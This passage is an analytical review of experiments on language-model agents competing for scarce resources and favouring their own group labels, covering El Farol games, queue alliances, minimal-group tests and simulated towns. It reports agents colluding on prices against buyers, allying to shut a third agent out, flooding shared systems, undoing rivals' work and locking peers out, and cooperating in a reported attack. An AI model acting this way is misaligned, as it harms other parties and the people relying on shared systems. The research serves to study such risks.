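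A control run would reshuffle the colours before every game, so that colour carried no information from one game to the next. Guards in this run may still shut everybody out, which would show exclusion without groups. Evidence of recognition would be that guards trained with fixed colours fire less at approaching agents of their own colour than at agents of the other colour at the same distance and angle. If matching pairs also hold the room longer than mixed pairs, that would suggest that colour helps them coordinate. Replacing one guard with an equally skilled stranger of the same colour would test whether the two guards depend on each other.

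Harm is harder to measure because red and blue pairs would hold the room equally often. Each colour's losses in some games could cancel its gains in others, so the two colours could have the same average harvest even if both discriminated severely. The experimenters would have to compare blue outsiders' harvest when two red agents start inside with their harvest in the same situation when colours are reshuffled.

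## Language-model agents competing for limited capacity

Most experiments on scarcity among language-model agents lack the orchard's map, doors and beams. In each round, every agent decides whether to request a unit of some resource, which slows down or fails if too many request it at once. An agent in such a game can only crowd the others out or, where the rules allow, help a partner get ahead of them; it can't drive them away.

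### The El Farol game

The usual starting point is the El Farol game, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. People want to go to the bar unless it is crowded, for example more than 60% full (*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, 2025). Everyone decides independently, and no shared forecast can be right. For example, if everyone expects the bar to be empty, they all go and it is full.

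In the version that Mori and Johnson used, $N$ agents share a resource with capacity $C$. If $A$ agents request it in a given round, agent $i$ earns

$$r_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if it requests and } A\le C,\\ +1 & \text{if it holds back and } A>C,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A round with $A>C$ is an overload. Every agent that requested the resource loses a point, and every agent that held back gains one, so an agent can win without receiving any of the resource.

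Other studies use different payoffs. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent that goes to the bar earns 10 if fewer than 70% of the agents attend and loses 2 otherwise, while staying home always earns 1. If $q$ is the chance of finding room, going earns $12q-2$ on average, which is better than staying home when $q$ exceeds one quarter. Mori and Johnson's rule usually requires a higher chance, so overload rates from the two games aren't comparable.

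### What random requests achieve

As a baseline, Mori and Johnson use agents that ignore the past and request at random with probability $C/N$. Average demand then equals $C$. With three agents and one place, each requests with probability 1/3, and

$$P(A=0)=\left(\tfrac23\right)^3=\tfrac{8}{27},\qquad P(A=1)=3\cdot\tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2=\tfrac{12}{27},\qquad P(A>1)=\tfrac{7}{27}\approx 25.9\%.$$

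If four agents compete for two places and each flips a coin to decide whether to request one, four of the 16 equally likely outcomes have three requests and one has four. An overload therefore occurs in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25%.

This baseline keeps the resource fairly safe, but a self-interested agent would not stick to it. Suppose three of the four agents flip coins. The fourth wins by requesting if at most one of the others requests, which happens half the time. It wins by holding back only if all three request, which happens one time in eight. (If exactly two others request, it loses either way.) It should therefore request every time. When all four request with the same probability $p$, no agent can gain by changing if

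$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2=p^3,$$

which gives $p\approx 0.65$ and an overload in about 57% of rounds. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that safety and payoff can point to different probabilities, and they told their agents to maximise payoff. To judge whether the resource was safe, one should compare the results with 31.25%, but 57% is the fairer comparison for judging how well the agents played.

The overload rate also doesn't measure how the resource is divided among agents. If two of the four agents always request and the other two never do, the system never overloads and every place is filled, but half the agents get nothing. Neither excluded agent can improve its score alone, because a third request would cause an overload. Mori and Johnson cite Duncan Whitehead's prediction that reinforcement learners in this game split into agents that always request and agents that never do. Exclusion could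 therefore become permanent even if agents don't recognize groups or use force.

### Larger and smaller models

Mori and Johnson's 43 runs each lasted 30 to 100 rounds and had one or two places. The attendance history shown to an agent typically covered the last five to ten rounds, and the agent's prompt could also include a short personality description, such as a preference for avoiding crowds.

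In a comparison of model sizes with four agents and two places, the smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Both rates are far above the random baseline. The smaller models' rate is close to the 57% expected from self-interested agents that randomise, and the larger models' rate is higher than that.

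Mori and Johnson caution that the runs differed in personality prompts and in how the experimenters added randomness, as well as in model size. The personality prompts alone had a very large effect. In runs with three large-model agents and one place, all three received the same description. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the two rates.

| Description given to all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
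|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Contrarian, does the opposite of the majority | 70% |
| Expects recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Optimistic, expects the bar to have room | 89% |

Changing the description shifted the overload rate by up to 64 percentage points, while the difference between model sizes was 18.7 points. If the larger models had more optimistic prompts, that alone could explain the difference between sizes.

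Mori and Johnson's explanation, similar reasoning over a shared history, implies a correlation between the agents' requests. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' requests, the variance of total demand is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=Np(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right],$$

so even a small positive correlation makes demand swing more widely. But correlation can't explain the 72.5% by itself. Each overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means an average demand of at least $3\times0.725\approx2.2$, which is already more than the two places available. Four entirely independent agents would produce the same overload rate if each requested 74% of the time.

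The measured correlations were also weak. Mori and Johnson's diversity index implies a typical correlation of about 0.06 to 0.14 in the runs with identical personalities. They warn that this index can miss similar behaviour when agents request almost every time, but in that case the main problem is that each agent requests too often.

Language-model agents can also underuse shared capacity. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, report groups that did not use capacity that had become available.

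### Are the three types tribes?

Mori and Johnson identified their "tribes" with k-means clustering, which always returns as many clusters as the researchers choose. They chose three, so the method would have returned three even if the agents had varied smoothly from cautious to greedy. However, a different clustering method gave a similar division. The table below gives the averages for each type. Its last column is the share of rounds with a request minus the share with a request during an overload.

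| Type | Agents | Requested | Requested during an overload | Received the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 74 (48.1%) | 84.5% | 73.7% | 10.8% |
| Aggressive | 42 (27.3%) | 58.6% | 20.6% | 38.0% |
| Conservative | 38 (24.7%) | 20.0% | 18.3% | 1.7% |

The types partly reflect what the experimenters told the agents. Of the agents described as cautious, 58% ended up in the Conservative type, while nearly three quarters of the optimists and pattern-followers ended up in the Opportunistic type.

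The types are also hard to reconcile with the comparison of model sizes. Mori and Johnson report that 19 of the 20 agents in their large-model experiments with four agents were of the Aggressive type, whose members requested during an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But if four agents overload two places in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must request during an overload in at least 54% of rounds, so the two results can't describe the same runs.

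These types are not groups in the sense used for the red agents, because the agents had no way to recognise one another and weren't even told in their prompts that the other players were language models. The Conservative agents did badly. Their longest waits for the resource averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them never received it in 100 rounds. The Opportunistic agents took part in the most overloads, which deprived others of the resource, but they received it themselves in only about one round in nine.

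In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, 20 language-model agents could move around and exchange messages. According to Mori and Johnson's summary, the agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's threshold. Such groups show that agents can become attached to one another, but they would be evidence of exclusion only if members also kept outsiders from the bar.

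### Groups written into the program

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) gave a similar game to seven agents built on small, older language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. These have 124 to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and are tiny by current standards. In each round, a model reads a list of recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. A separate program adds up the probabilities the model assigns to numbers from 0 to $C$. The sum, $p_{\text{LLM}}$, is the model's forecast that demand will stay within capacity. The agent then requests with probability

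$$p_{\text{eff}}=p_i\,p_{\text{LLM}}+(1-p_i)(1-p_{\text{LLM}}),$$

where $p_i$ is its disposition, a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast is 0.8, a pure follower ($p_i=1$) requests with probability 0.8 and a pure anti-follower ($p_i=0$) with probability 0.2. The models only continue a list of numbers. They receive no description of the game, and the program makes the final draw.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

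| Level | Language models | Disposition | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasts play no part; agents request with probability $C/N$ | Fixed | No |
| 2 | Identical | Adapts to rewards | No |
| 3 | Different | Fixed | No |
| 4 | Different | Adapts to rewards | No |
| 5 | Different | Adapts to rewards | Yes |

When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the lowest overload and level 2 the highest. When there were more places, levels 4 and 5 did best, with overload close to zero. Level 1 is the random baseline, so the title's claim about intelligence means only that independent coin flips beat the more elaborate systems when places were scarce.

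Grouping reduced overload when places were scarce. With seven agents and two places, the overload rate was 11.9 percentage points lower at level 5 than at level 4. The paper reports the same difference for fifteen agents and six places. With fifteen agents and ten places, grouping raised the overload rate by 8.9 percentage points.

Johnson explains this by the size of the groups. Agents at level 5 usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. A block of $k$ agents that always act together adds either $k$ requests or none, so if it requests half the time, it adds $k^2/4$ to the variance of demand. The variances of independent blocks add up. Leaving out the common factor of 1/4, the comparison is

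$$3^2+3^2+1^2=19 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 7^2=49$$

for a single herd of seven. In Johnson's account, scarcity makes large swings in demand dangerous, and the groups limit them by preventing all seven agents from acting together. When capacity is plentiful, the same groups become a disadvantage. Demand stays around three or four and doesn't rise to fill five or six places, but if both groups of three request at once, they overload a resource with five places. Agents without groups spread their requests more evenly.

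The variance argument explains the size of the swings better than the frequency of overload. With two places, a herd of seven that requests half the time causes an overload in 50% of rounds. If the seven instead form two independent groups of three and a single agent, an overload occurs whenever either group requests, which is 75% of rounds. Smaller swings alone would make overload more frequent in this example. The reduction in overload that Johnson measured is still well supported, since levels 4 and 5 used the same 20 random seeds. But grouping probably also changed how often the agents requested.

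At level 5 with a single place, followers won 84.2% of the time, although the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. This is possible because the payoff rule also counts holding back during an overload as a win. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so a follower could have won by getting the resource in at most 8.5% of rounds. Its other wins, in at least 75.7% of rounds, must have come from holding back while too many others requested. Johnson describes this as individual profit from tribal dominance, but nobody received the resource in most of the rounds a follower won, and a hospital device that needed the channel would gain nothing from winning that way.

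Johnson programmed the mechanism that formed the groups, so they did not arise from the agents' own reasoning. The mechanism placed agents with similar dispositions together, tracked their loyalty through shared performance and moved an agent to a better-matching group when its loyalty fell too low. Johnson also spaced the starting dispositions evenly between 0 and 1, so followers and anti-followers existed from the start. Johnson says it is an open question whether agents would form equivalent groups through interaction alone.

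### Asking for more than a fair share

In the El Farol game, an overload penalizes every requester equally. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a game in which an agent gets more by requesting more. Five language-model agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each requests between 2 and 8 units per round. If the requests total more than 20, each agent gets its request multiplied by $(20/\text{total})^2$.

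If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If one requests 8 while the others stay at 4, it gets 5.6 and each of the others gets 2.8. An agent always does best for itself by requesting 8, but if all five do so, each gets 2 and half the server's power is lost.

Huang and colleagues told some agents to put their own task first, others to put staying within capacity first, and the rest to pursue both without a stated priority. The agents used the server less efficiently when told to put their own task first, but some efficiency was lost under all three instructions. This is an ordinary tragedy of the commons, since the agents harmed one another without forming groups.

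Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly flooded the system with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic attributes such failures to how similarly copies of one model behave. For example, when 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their copy of the project the same name.

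### An alliance in a queue

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to group exploitation. Agents A, B and C compete for one graphics processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost \$30 each, and the next 24 cost \$150 each. An agent starts with \$180, just enough for its first stage at the low price, and earns \$500 when it completes that stage. The second stage costs \$120 at the low price but \$600 at the high one, which no agent can afford.

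The queue starts in the order A, B, C. An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back and may use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front. These rules produce the following outcomes in the cheap hours.

| Order in the cheap hours | A completes | B completes | C completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (no guarantees) | First stage | First stage | First stage |
| A, C, A, C (free guarantees) | Both stages | Nothing | Both stages |
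| A, C, A (guarantees cost \$80) | Both stages | Nothing | First stage |

Without guarantees, only two cheap hours remain after the first three stages, so nobody can finish. An alliance between A and C lets both finish, but B never starts. Compared with the queue without guarantees, B loses its first stage and the \$500 it would have earned.

In four of Huang and colleagues' six trials, A finished its first stage and then used a guarantee for C. A's stated reason was "Creating an ally" in some logs and disrupting its rivals at no cost to itself in others. C moved A to the front in four of the six trials and B in the other two. With free guarantees, the full alliance tended to form. When each guarantee cost \$80, A had no reason to pay for C's second stage once its own job was finished, so the alliance ended early.

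Huang and colleagues report fewer monopolisation failures with the fee, but they count a failure only when some agents use up all the cheap hours and another can't finish. The fee weakened the alliance between A and C, which use 16 of the 20 cheap hours. B still can't start, since its first stage takes six hours and would cost \$900 at the high price. This isn't counted as a failure because A and C didn't use all the cheap hours.

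A and C acted for each other's benefit at B's expense, which is better evidence of joint exclusion than either El Farol study provides. But the rules explain much of this result. A guarantee for B would have changed nothing, because B was already next in line, and nobody could finish without some alliance. The agents had no lasting group to recognise, only a useful partner and later a favour to return. Repeating the trials with the same partners but a different starting order would show whether A and C still ally when the order no longer makes it advantageous.

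### Sellers and their customers

Price collusion also needs coordination, but it harms buyers, who don't take part in the game. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods that cost them 10 each. The lowest price won the sale, and sellers could message one another over ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed high.

The agents colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also favoured long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference. A rising price also counted as collusion, even if it stayed close to cost.

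Anthropic found more explicit collusion in a similar game with three to eight sellers. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. The private agreement is clear evidence of coordination, but the matching prices are weaker evidence because copies of one model with identical costs might choose the same price anyway. In both experiments, every seller could join in, so they didn't need to recognise an in-group among their competitors.

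### Conflicting instructions on one project

Anthropic also studied agents that couldn't all succeed because their instructions conflicted. It gave three copies of one model the same software project and told each to convert it to a different programming language. At first, the agents had no information about one another. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each of several of its models.

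The agents soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction. They undid it, protected their own, and in many runs tried to lock the others out. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

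Runs often ended peacefully when agents realised that the others had received conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents apologised, removed the harmful changes and asked a human to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original assignments. But more capable agents were not always gentler, and some locked the others out first and restored their access later.

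This is strong evidence that language-model agents can exclude one another from shared work without being told to. An agent that won by force shut out both of its competitors, as the lone beam holder did in the commons game, so the harm didn't require a group. The three agents fought even though they ran on the same model. But they began without knowing about one another, so the test can't show what they would have done if told from the start that the others were copies of themselves.

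### Simulated worlds

The company Emergence AI placed language-model agents in a much richer setting. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. The agents can talk, vote, trade credits, steal, hit one another and set fire to buildings, and they die if they run out of energy. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report one representative 15-day run of each.

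| Model in the town | Survivors out of ten | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose rapidly until all had died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little |
| All four models | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

Fortune (2026) reports 183 crimes in the Grok town, whose population died out within four days. The town run by GPT-5-mini also died out, but with hardly any crime, so a collapse doesn't mean that agents fought over resources. The crime count also doesn't show whether a group attacked outsiders or agents fought indiscriminately. The mixed town's logs identify both the agents and their models, so comparing attacks within and between models could show whether agents spared those that ran on the same model.

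## Language-model agents that favour their own label

Agents in a simulated town have many reasons to attack or spare one another, which makes it hard to tell what a shared label does by itself. Psychologists have a simpler test, the minimal-group design, which Henri Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971. An experimenter sorts people into two arbitrary groups and asks each person to divide points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. People tend to favour their own group even though they gain nothing by it.

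Experimenters can assign language-model agents to groups simply by writing the groups into the prompt. Using this method, Messi Lee reported a minimal-group bias like the human one in *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026). *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) also reports bias when the only group cues were "us" and "them". Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, points out a weakness in Lee's design and similar ones. The agent makes a single decision about peers it has never dealt with, and it loses nothing by giving points away. The label is the only difference between the two candidates, so the agent has no other basis for its choice.

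### Adding a history and a cost

Chen put eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and reshuffled the names for every new society. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The program logged every gift and the groups of the agents involved, so by the end each agent had a record of about thirty events. Each agent then made separate decisions that differed in one respect at a time, such as whether it could see its log or the candidates' labels.

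In the costless version of the task, an agent had to give all ten points away. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked. Chen measures favouritism $F$ as the points an agent gives to the in-group candidate minus the points it gives to the out-group candidate, and separates two influences on it:

$$\text{cue effect}=F_{\text{label}}-F_{\text{neither}},\qquad \text{history effect}=F_{\text{label and history}}-F_{\text{label}}.$$

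The cue effect is the label's effect when the agent has no history to go on. The history effect is the additional effect of the ten rounds while the label stays visible. The results below are for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Version of the task | Cue effect | History effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving costs nothing | 6.23 | 0.42 | 6.65 |
| The agent can keep points | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.61 |

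If the agent treats two unlabelled strangers alike, a cue effect of 6.23 means that it gives about 8.1 points to its own group and 1.9 to the other. When the agent could keep points, most of that effect disappeared, and the ten rounds of history influenced it more than the label did. When it had both label and history, it favoured its group by about the same amount whether or not it could keep points.

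Chen ran about 4,400 societies on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Cue, costless | Cue, costly | History, costless | History, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 4.76 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
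| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

For eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, the history effect in the costly version was about 3.5 to 8 points. The effect grew with the number of rounds, though for gpt-5.6-terra it was close to its maximum after only two.

Part of this contrast comes from how Chen measures favouritism. An agent that keeps most of its points can't produce a large gap between what it gives each side. Without a history, agents on most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, so the gap could be at most 6.6 points and on some models only 1.3. With a history, they kept no more than 2.8. Suppose an agent always gives its own side 70% of what it hands out. The gap is 1.6 points if it hands out 4 points without a history, and 3.6 if it hands out 9 with one. Its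 history effect would then be 2 points, even though it gave its own side the same share both times.

The label also loses less influence than the drop in the cue effect suggests. In one follow-up, Chen changed the prompt a phrase at a time. When the agent could keep points, it kept about four, and the cue effect fell to about 2.6. A gap of 2.6 means the remaining six points were split about 4.3 to 1.7, though Chen describes the split as almost even. The in-group therefore got 72% of what the agent gave away, compared with 81% in the costless version for gpt-4.1-mini.

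The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 for gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 for gpt-4o. The effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings for the nine stronger models, the only ones for which Chen makes the full claim about history.

### What the agents had watched

To find out which part of an agent's history, if any, makes it favour its group, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with invented ones and controlled what each agent's log contained. The results below are for favouritism in the costly task, with labels hidden when the agents chose.

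| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other | Insider had been stingy, outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
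| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Agents that had seen everyone split evenly showed little or no favouritism. On all eighteen models, agents that had seen their own group favour the other group also favoured the other group. A change in generosity can't explain that reversal, because it would change the size of the gap but not its direction.

In the last column, each group had favoured its own members, but the insider on offer had given the agent at most 2 points out of ten every time, while the outsider had given it at least 8. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models preferred the generous outsider, and the four smallest still preferred the insider. When Chen showed the labels at the moment of choice, mid-sized models such as gpt-4.1 moved back towards their own group. The agents' choices therefore depend on both an individual's record and its label, and the record counts for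 more in stronger models.

The label matters most when agents deal with strangers. Chen introduced one newcomer from each group, neither of whom had dealt with anyone before. On gpt-4.1-mini, ten rounds of live history raised favouritism towards the in-group newcomer by 3.49 points, nearly as much as towards a familiar member. In another test, Chen hid the labels and renamed familiar peers so that agents couldn't recognise individuals or their groups. Favouritism then fell to about zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models.

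GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 all split the points evenly in live play, Astra in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points after a scripted history in which each group had favoured itself. Its favouritism was 5.0 points when the log contained only other agents' gifts, and 0.2 when it contained only Astra's own past gifts. In live play, every Astra agent had opened with an even split, so the agents saw only even splits and kept making them. Astra agents might therefore discriminate if they joined agents that already did. Opus would probably be slower to follow, because it copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own.

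### Attachment or observed behaviour

Chen argues that in-group favouritism comes from conformity, meaning that agents copy what they have watched their group do and use the label to extend that behaviour to strangers. Another explanation is that an agent takes on a group identity and comes to value its group for its own sake. The reversal in the scripted histories and the behaviour of agents that changed groups are both hard to reconcile with a fixed attachment. On fourteen of fifteen models, an agent that had moved favoured strangers with its new label over strangers with its old one. Agents on three of the models mostly said that they still preferred the old group, even though they gave their points to the new one.

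But agents might also be repaying favours. In-group members have been generous to the agent personally if each group favoured itself, and stingy if the agent's group favoured the other side. The stronger models' preference for the generous outsider fits repayment at least as well as conformity. An agent that favours an unknown newcomer can't be repaying that individual, but it could be guessing the newcomer's character from the record of the newcomer's group, like the learners in the boat race that chose rowers by colour.

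Chen's experiments on betrayal give some support to conformity over repayment as an explanation for favouritism. Two named members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. On most models, the agent then kept 8 or 9 of its ten points, even when the candidate from its own group had taken no part. In separate versions, the perpetrators apologised, the perpetrators returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. On gpt-5.6-terra, favouritism towards the in-group fifteen rounds after the betrayal was 2.3 with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. If the agent were only tracking what it was owed, returning the points should have had the largest effect. The reprimand may have had a larger one because it showed the agent how the group expects members to behave.

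Copying and repayment don't explain why a label affects an agent that hasn't seen anything yet. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured this effect in a task with no points to divide. They showed twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a question together with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The rate was 16.4% when the experimenters assigned both the model and its peers to Group Blue, and 4.2% when the peers were in Group Green instead. In a similar human experiment, the rates were 32% without labels, 58% with in-group peers and 8% with out-group peers.

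Telling the models to reason before answering reduced these effects, much as the option to keep points did in Chen's task. With reasoning, the rates were 6.7% without labels, 8.0% for Blue and 4.8% for Green. The remaining differences are small, but they are hard to explain by experience because the models had no history with these peers.

A small initial bias can still matter if later learning amplifies it. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 agents that exchange opinions and keep an estimate of how far to trust each of the others. Agreement increases trust, and a trusted agent's opinion carries more weight. If $h$ is how strongly an agent agrees with a message, with negative values for disagreement, a biased agent works with

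$$h' = h+b\ \text{ for a sender with its own label},\qquad h' = h-b\ \text{ for any other sender}.$$

With $b=0.5$, a mild disagreement of $h=-0.3$ becomes an agreement of 0.2 if the sender has the same label, and trust grows, but it becomes a disagreement of −0.8 if the sender has the other label, and trust falls. Depending on $b$ and on how many agents were biased, trust could come to follow the labels, whether or not opinions did too. Two camps unrelated to the labels could also form.

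When Caticha and colleagues tested their learning rule on a language model, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 86% of 712 measured changes in trust. Their simulated societies contained no language models, so they show how a label and a history could reinforce each other, but not that this happened in Chen's societies.

### Labels in mixed populations

Some systems combine models from several developers, and each agent's prompt may name the model behind every other agent. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) built groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two peers of its choice.

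In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove one another, by a majority of about two thirds, until the number of agents left was no larger than the smallest family's original size. The agents succeeded or failed as a group, and an agent gained nothing from having a member of its own family win or survive.

Some prompts named the agents' true families, some named false ones and others named none. In further runs, colours replaced the family names. The researchers recorded how often each agent's next vote matched one that a peer had sent it, used a standard algorithm to find clusters of agents that agreed with one another, and scored how closely the clusters matched the labels. A score near 0 means the clusters and labels are unrelated, and 1 means they coincide. With three families of three agents each, the average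 scores were as follows.

| Labels in the prompt | Clusters compared with | Electing a leader | Voting agents out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True families | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| False families | Labels shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| False families | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled colours | Labels shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

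The agents sided with others that had the same label, whichever model produced the messages. Across all group sizes, the clusters followed the labels in all 24 experiments with true or false family names. In the 12 experiments without names, the clusters never followed the families. The results with colours also make it unlikely that the models were acting on the reputations of particular developers.

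The split hurt the groups' performance. Labelled groups needed 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Labels did the most harm when twelve agents had to vote one another out, cutting the success rate by 39%. In a third test, each group elected a leader to answer a hard science question on its behalf, and labelled groups were right about 10% less often than unlabelled ones.

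Loyalty to a label could cause this through the voting rules. In a group of nine, a leader needs seven votes, so a candidate backed only by its own family of three falls four short. In the other game, two families can combine their six votes to remove the third. Each further removal then takes four votes from the six remaining agents, so two loyal families of three can't remove anyone else until an agent votes against its own family.

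These agents recognised a label and coordinated around it, but this slowed agreement for the whole group, and a removed agent lost nothing of its own. An agent also gave up nothing by siding with its own label, as in Chen's penalty-free task, so a penalty for doing so might weaken the split. A useful control would be nine agents with nine different colours. If they also took longer to agree, part of the delay would come from the extra information in the prompt and not from groups.

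Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports, citing an independent investigation, that OpenAI agents in cybersecurity tests worked together to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026, although according to Caticha and colleagues the agents had separate tasks. The agents cooperated on a large scale, but this was not a shared-resource game because they were not competing with a rival group for a limited supply.

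### Human patterns in the training text

Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about loyalty, prejudice and the minimal-group experiments. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a comment on an earlier audit of language models, attributes their "us versus them" bias to biased training data. A model tested in a minimal-group experiment might even recognise it and supply the famous result.

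*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested for this with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. When the prompt named the minimal-group design, the model showed modest favouritism, with an index of 0.22 to 0.25 in the standard version and 0.13 to 0.15 in an altered one. The drop is consistent with familiarity contributing to the effect. In one condition, the model refused to divide the points in 23.8% of trials when it had no assigned personality and in about 2% when it had one. An average that leaves out refusals therefore covers only the trials in which the model divided the points.

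Chen answers the objection with the reversed history. A model that recited the textbook finding would favour its own group whatever it had watched, and none of the eighteen did. This is a good argument against recitation, but the models could still be imitating people in a more general way. Human text is also full of people who follow their group's example and return favours, and the models could have learned conformity from it.

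For predicting what agents will do, whether a pattern holds in unfamiliar settings matters more than where it came from. The history effect in the stronger models holds up fairly well, since it survived every rewording. The effect on gpt-4.1-mini vanished in plain prose, so it looks more like a response to one particular prompt.

### From points to a depletable supply

These experiments are a limited guide to harvesting in the orchard, because points, unlike apples, can't run out. Chen's agents receive ten new points for every decision, however they used the last ten, so an agent that keeps its points leaves no less for the next round.

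The harm to outsiders is also smaller than one might expect from the favouritism scores. In the costless version with two groups of four, an agent receives an average of 10 points a round if everyone splits evenly, 5 from its own group and 5 from the other. If everyone gives everything to their own group, the agent still receives 10, all from its own group, so the average loss under the harm measure $H$ is zero. One group can lose only if the other favours itself more strongly or has some other advantage, such as holding the rich corner in the orchard. Chen's agents also don't have to act together, since each divides its points alone.

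This evidence therefore covers recognition better than any other part of group exploitation. An agent that favours its own label when dividing points might also avoid using its beam on agents with that label, but attacking an outsider is a large step from withholding a gift. Scarcity could also change the behaviour. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) varied scarcity together with the visibility of labels in 500-turn simulations, but it measured bias by trust between agents rather than by the state of a shared stock.

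Chen's account makes a prediction that could be tested in an orchard. Before the run, an experimenter could give language-model agents one of two invented harvest logs. In one log, red agents leave the last apples in a patch for each other and drive blue agents away. In the other, they leave apples for everyone. The labels and trees would be the same in both runs. If agents copy the behaviour they have seen, red agents should exclude blue ones much more often after the first log. If the label alone is enough to cause exclusion, the choice of log should make little difference.

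## How group coordination is detected

Suppose an experimenter ran the orchard test with the two invented logs, and the blue agents harvested less after the log in which red agents drive blue ones away. The red agents might have acted as a group, but they might also have become greedier towards everyone, or each might have chased blue agents on its own. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would have to measure recognition, coordination and harm separately.

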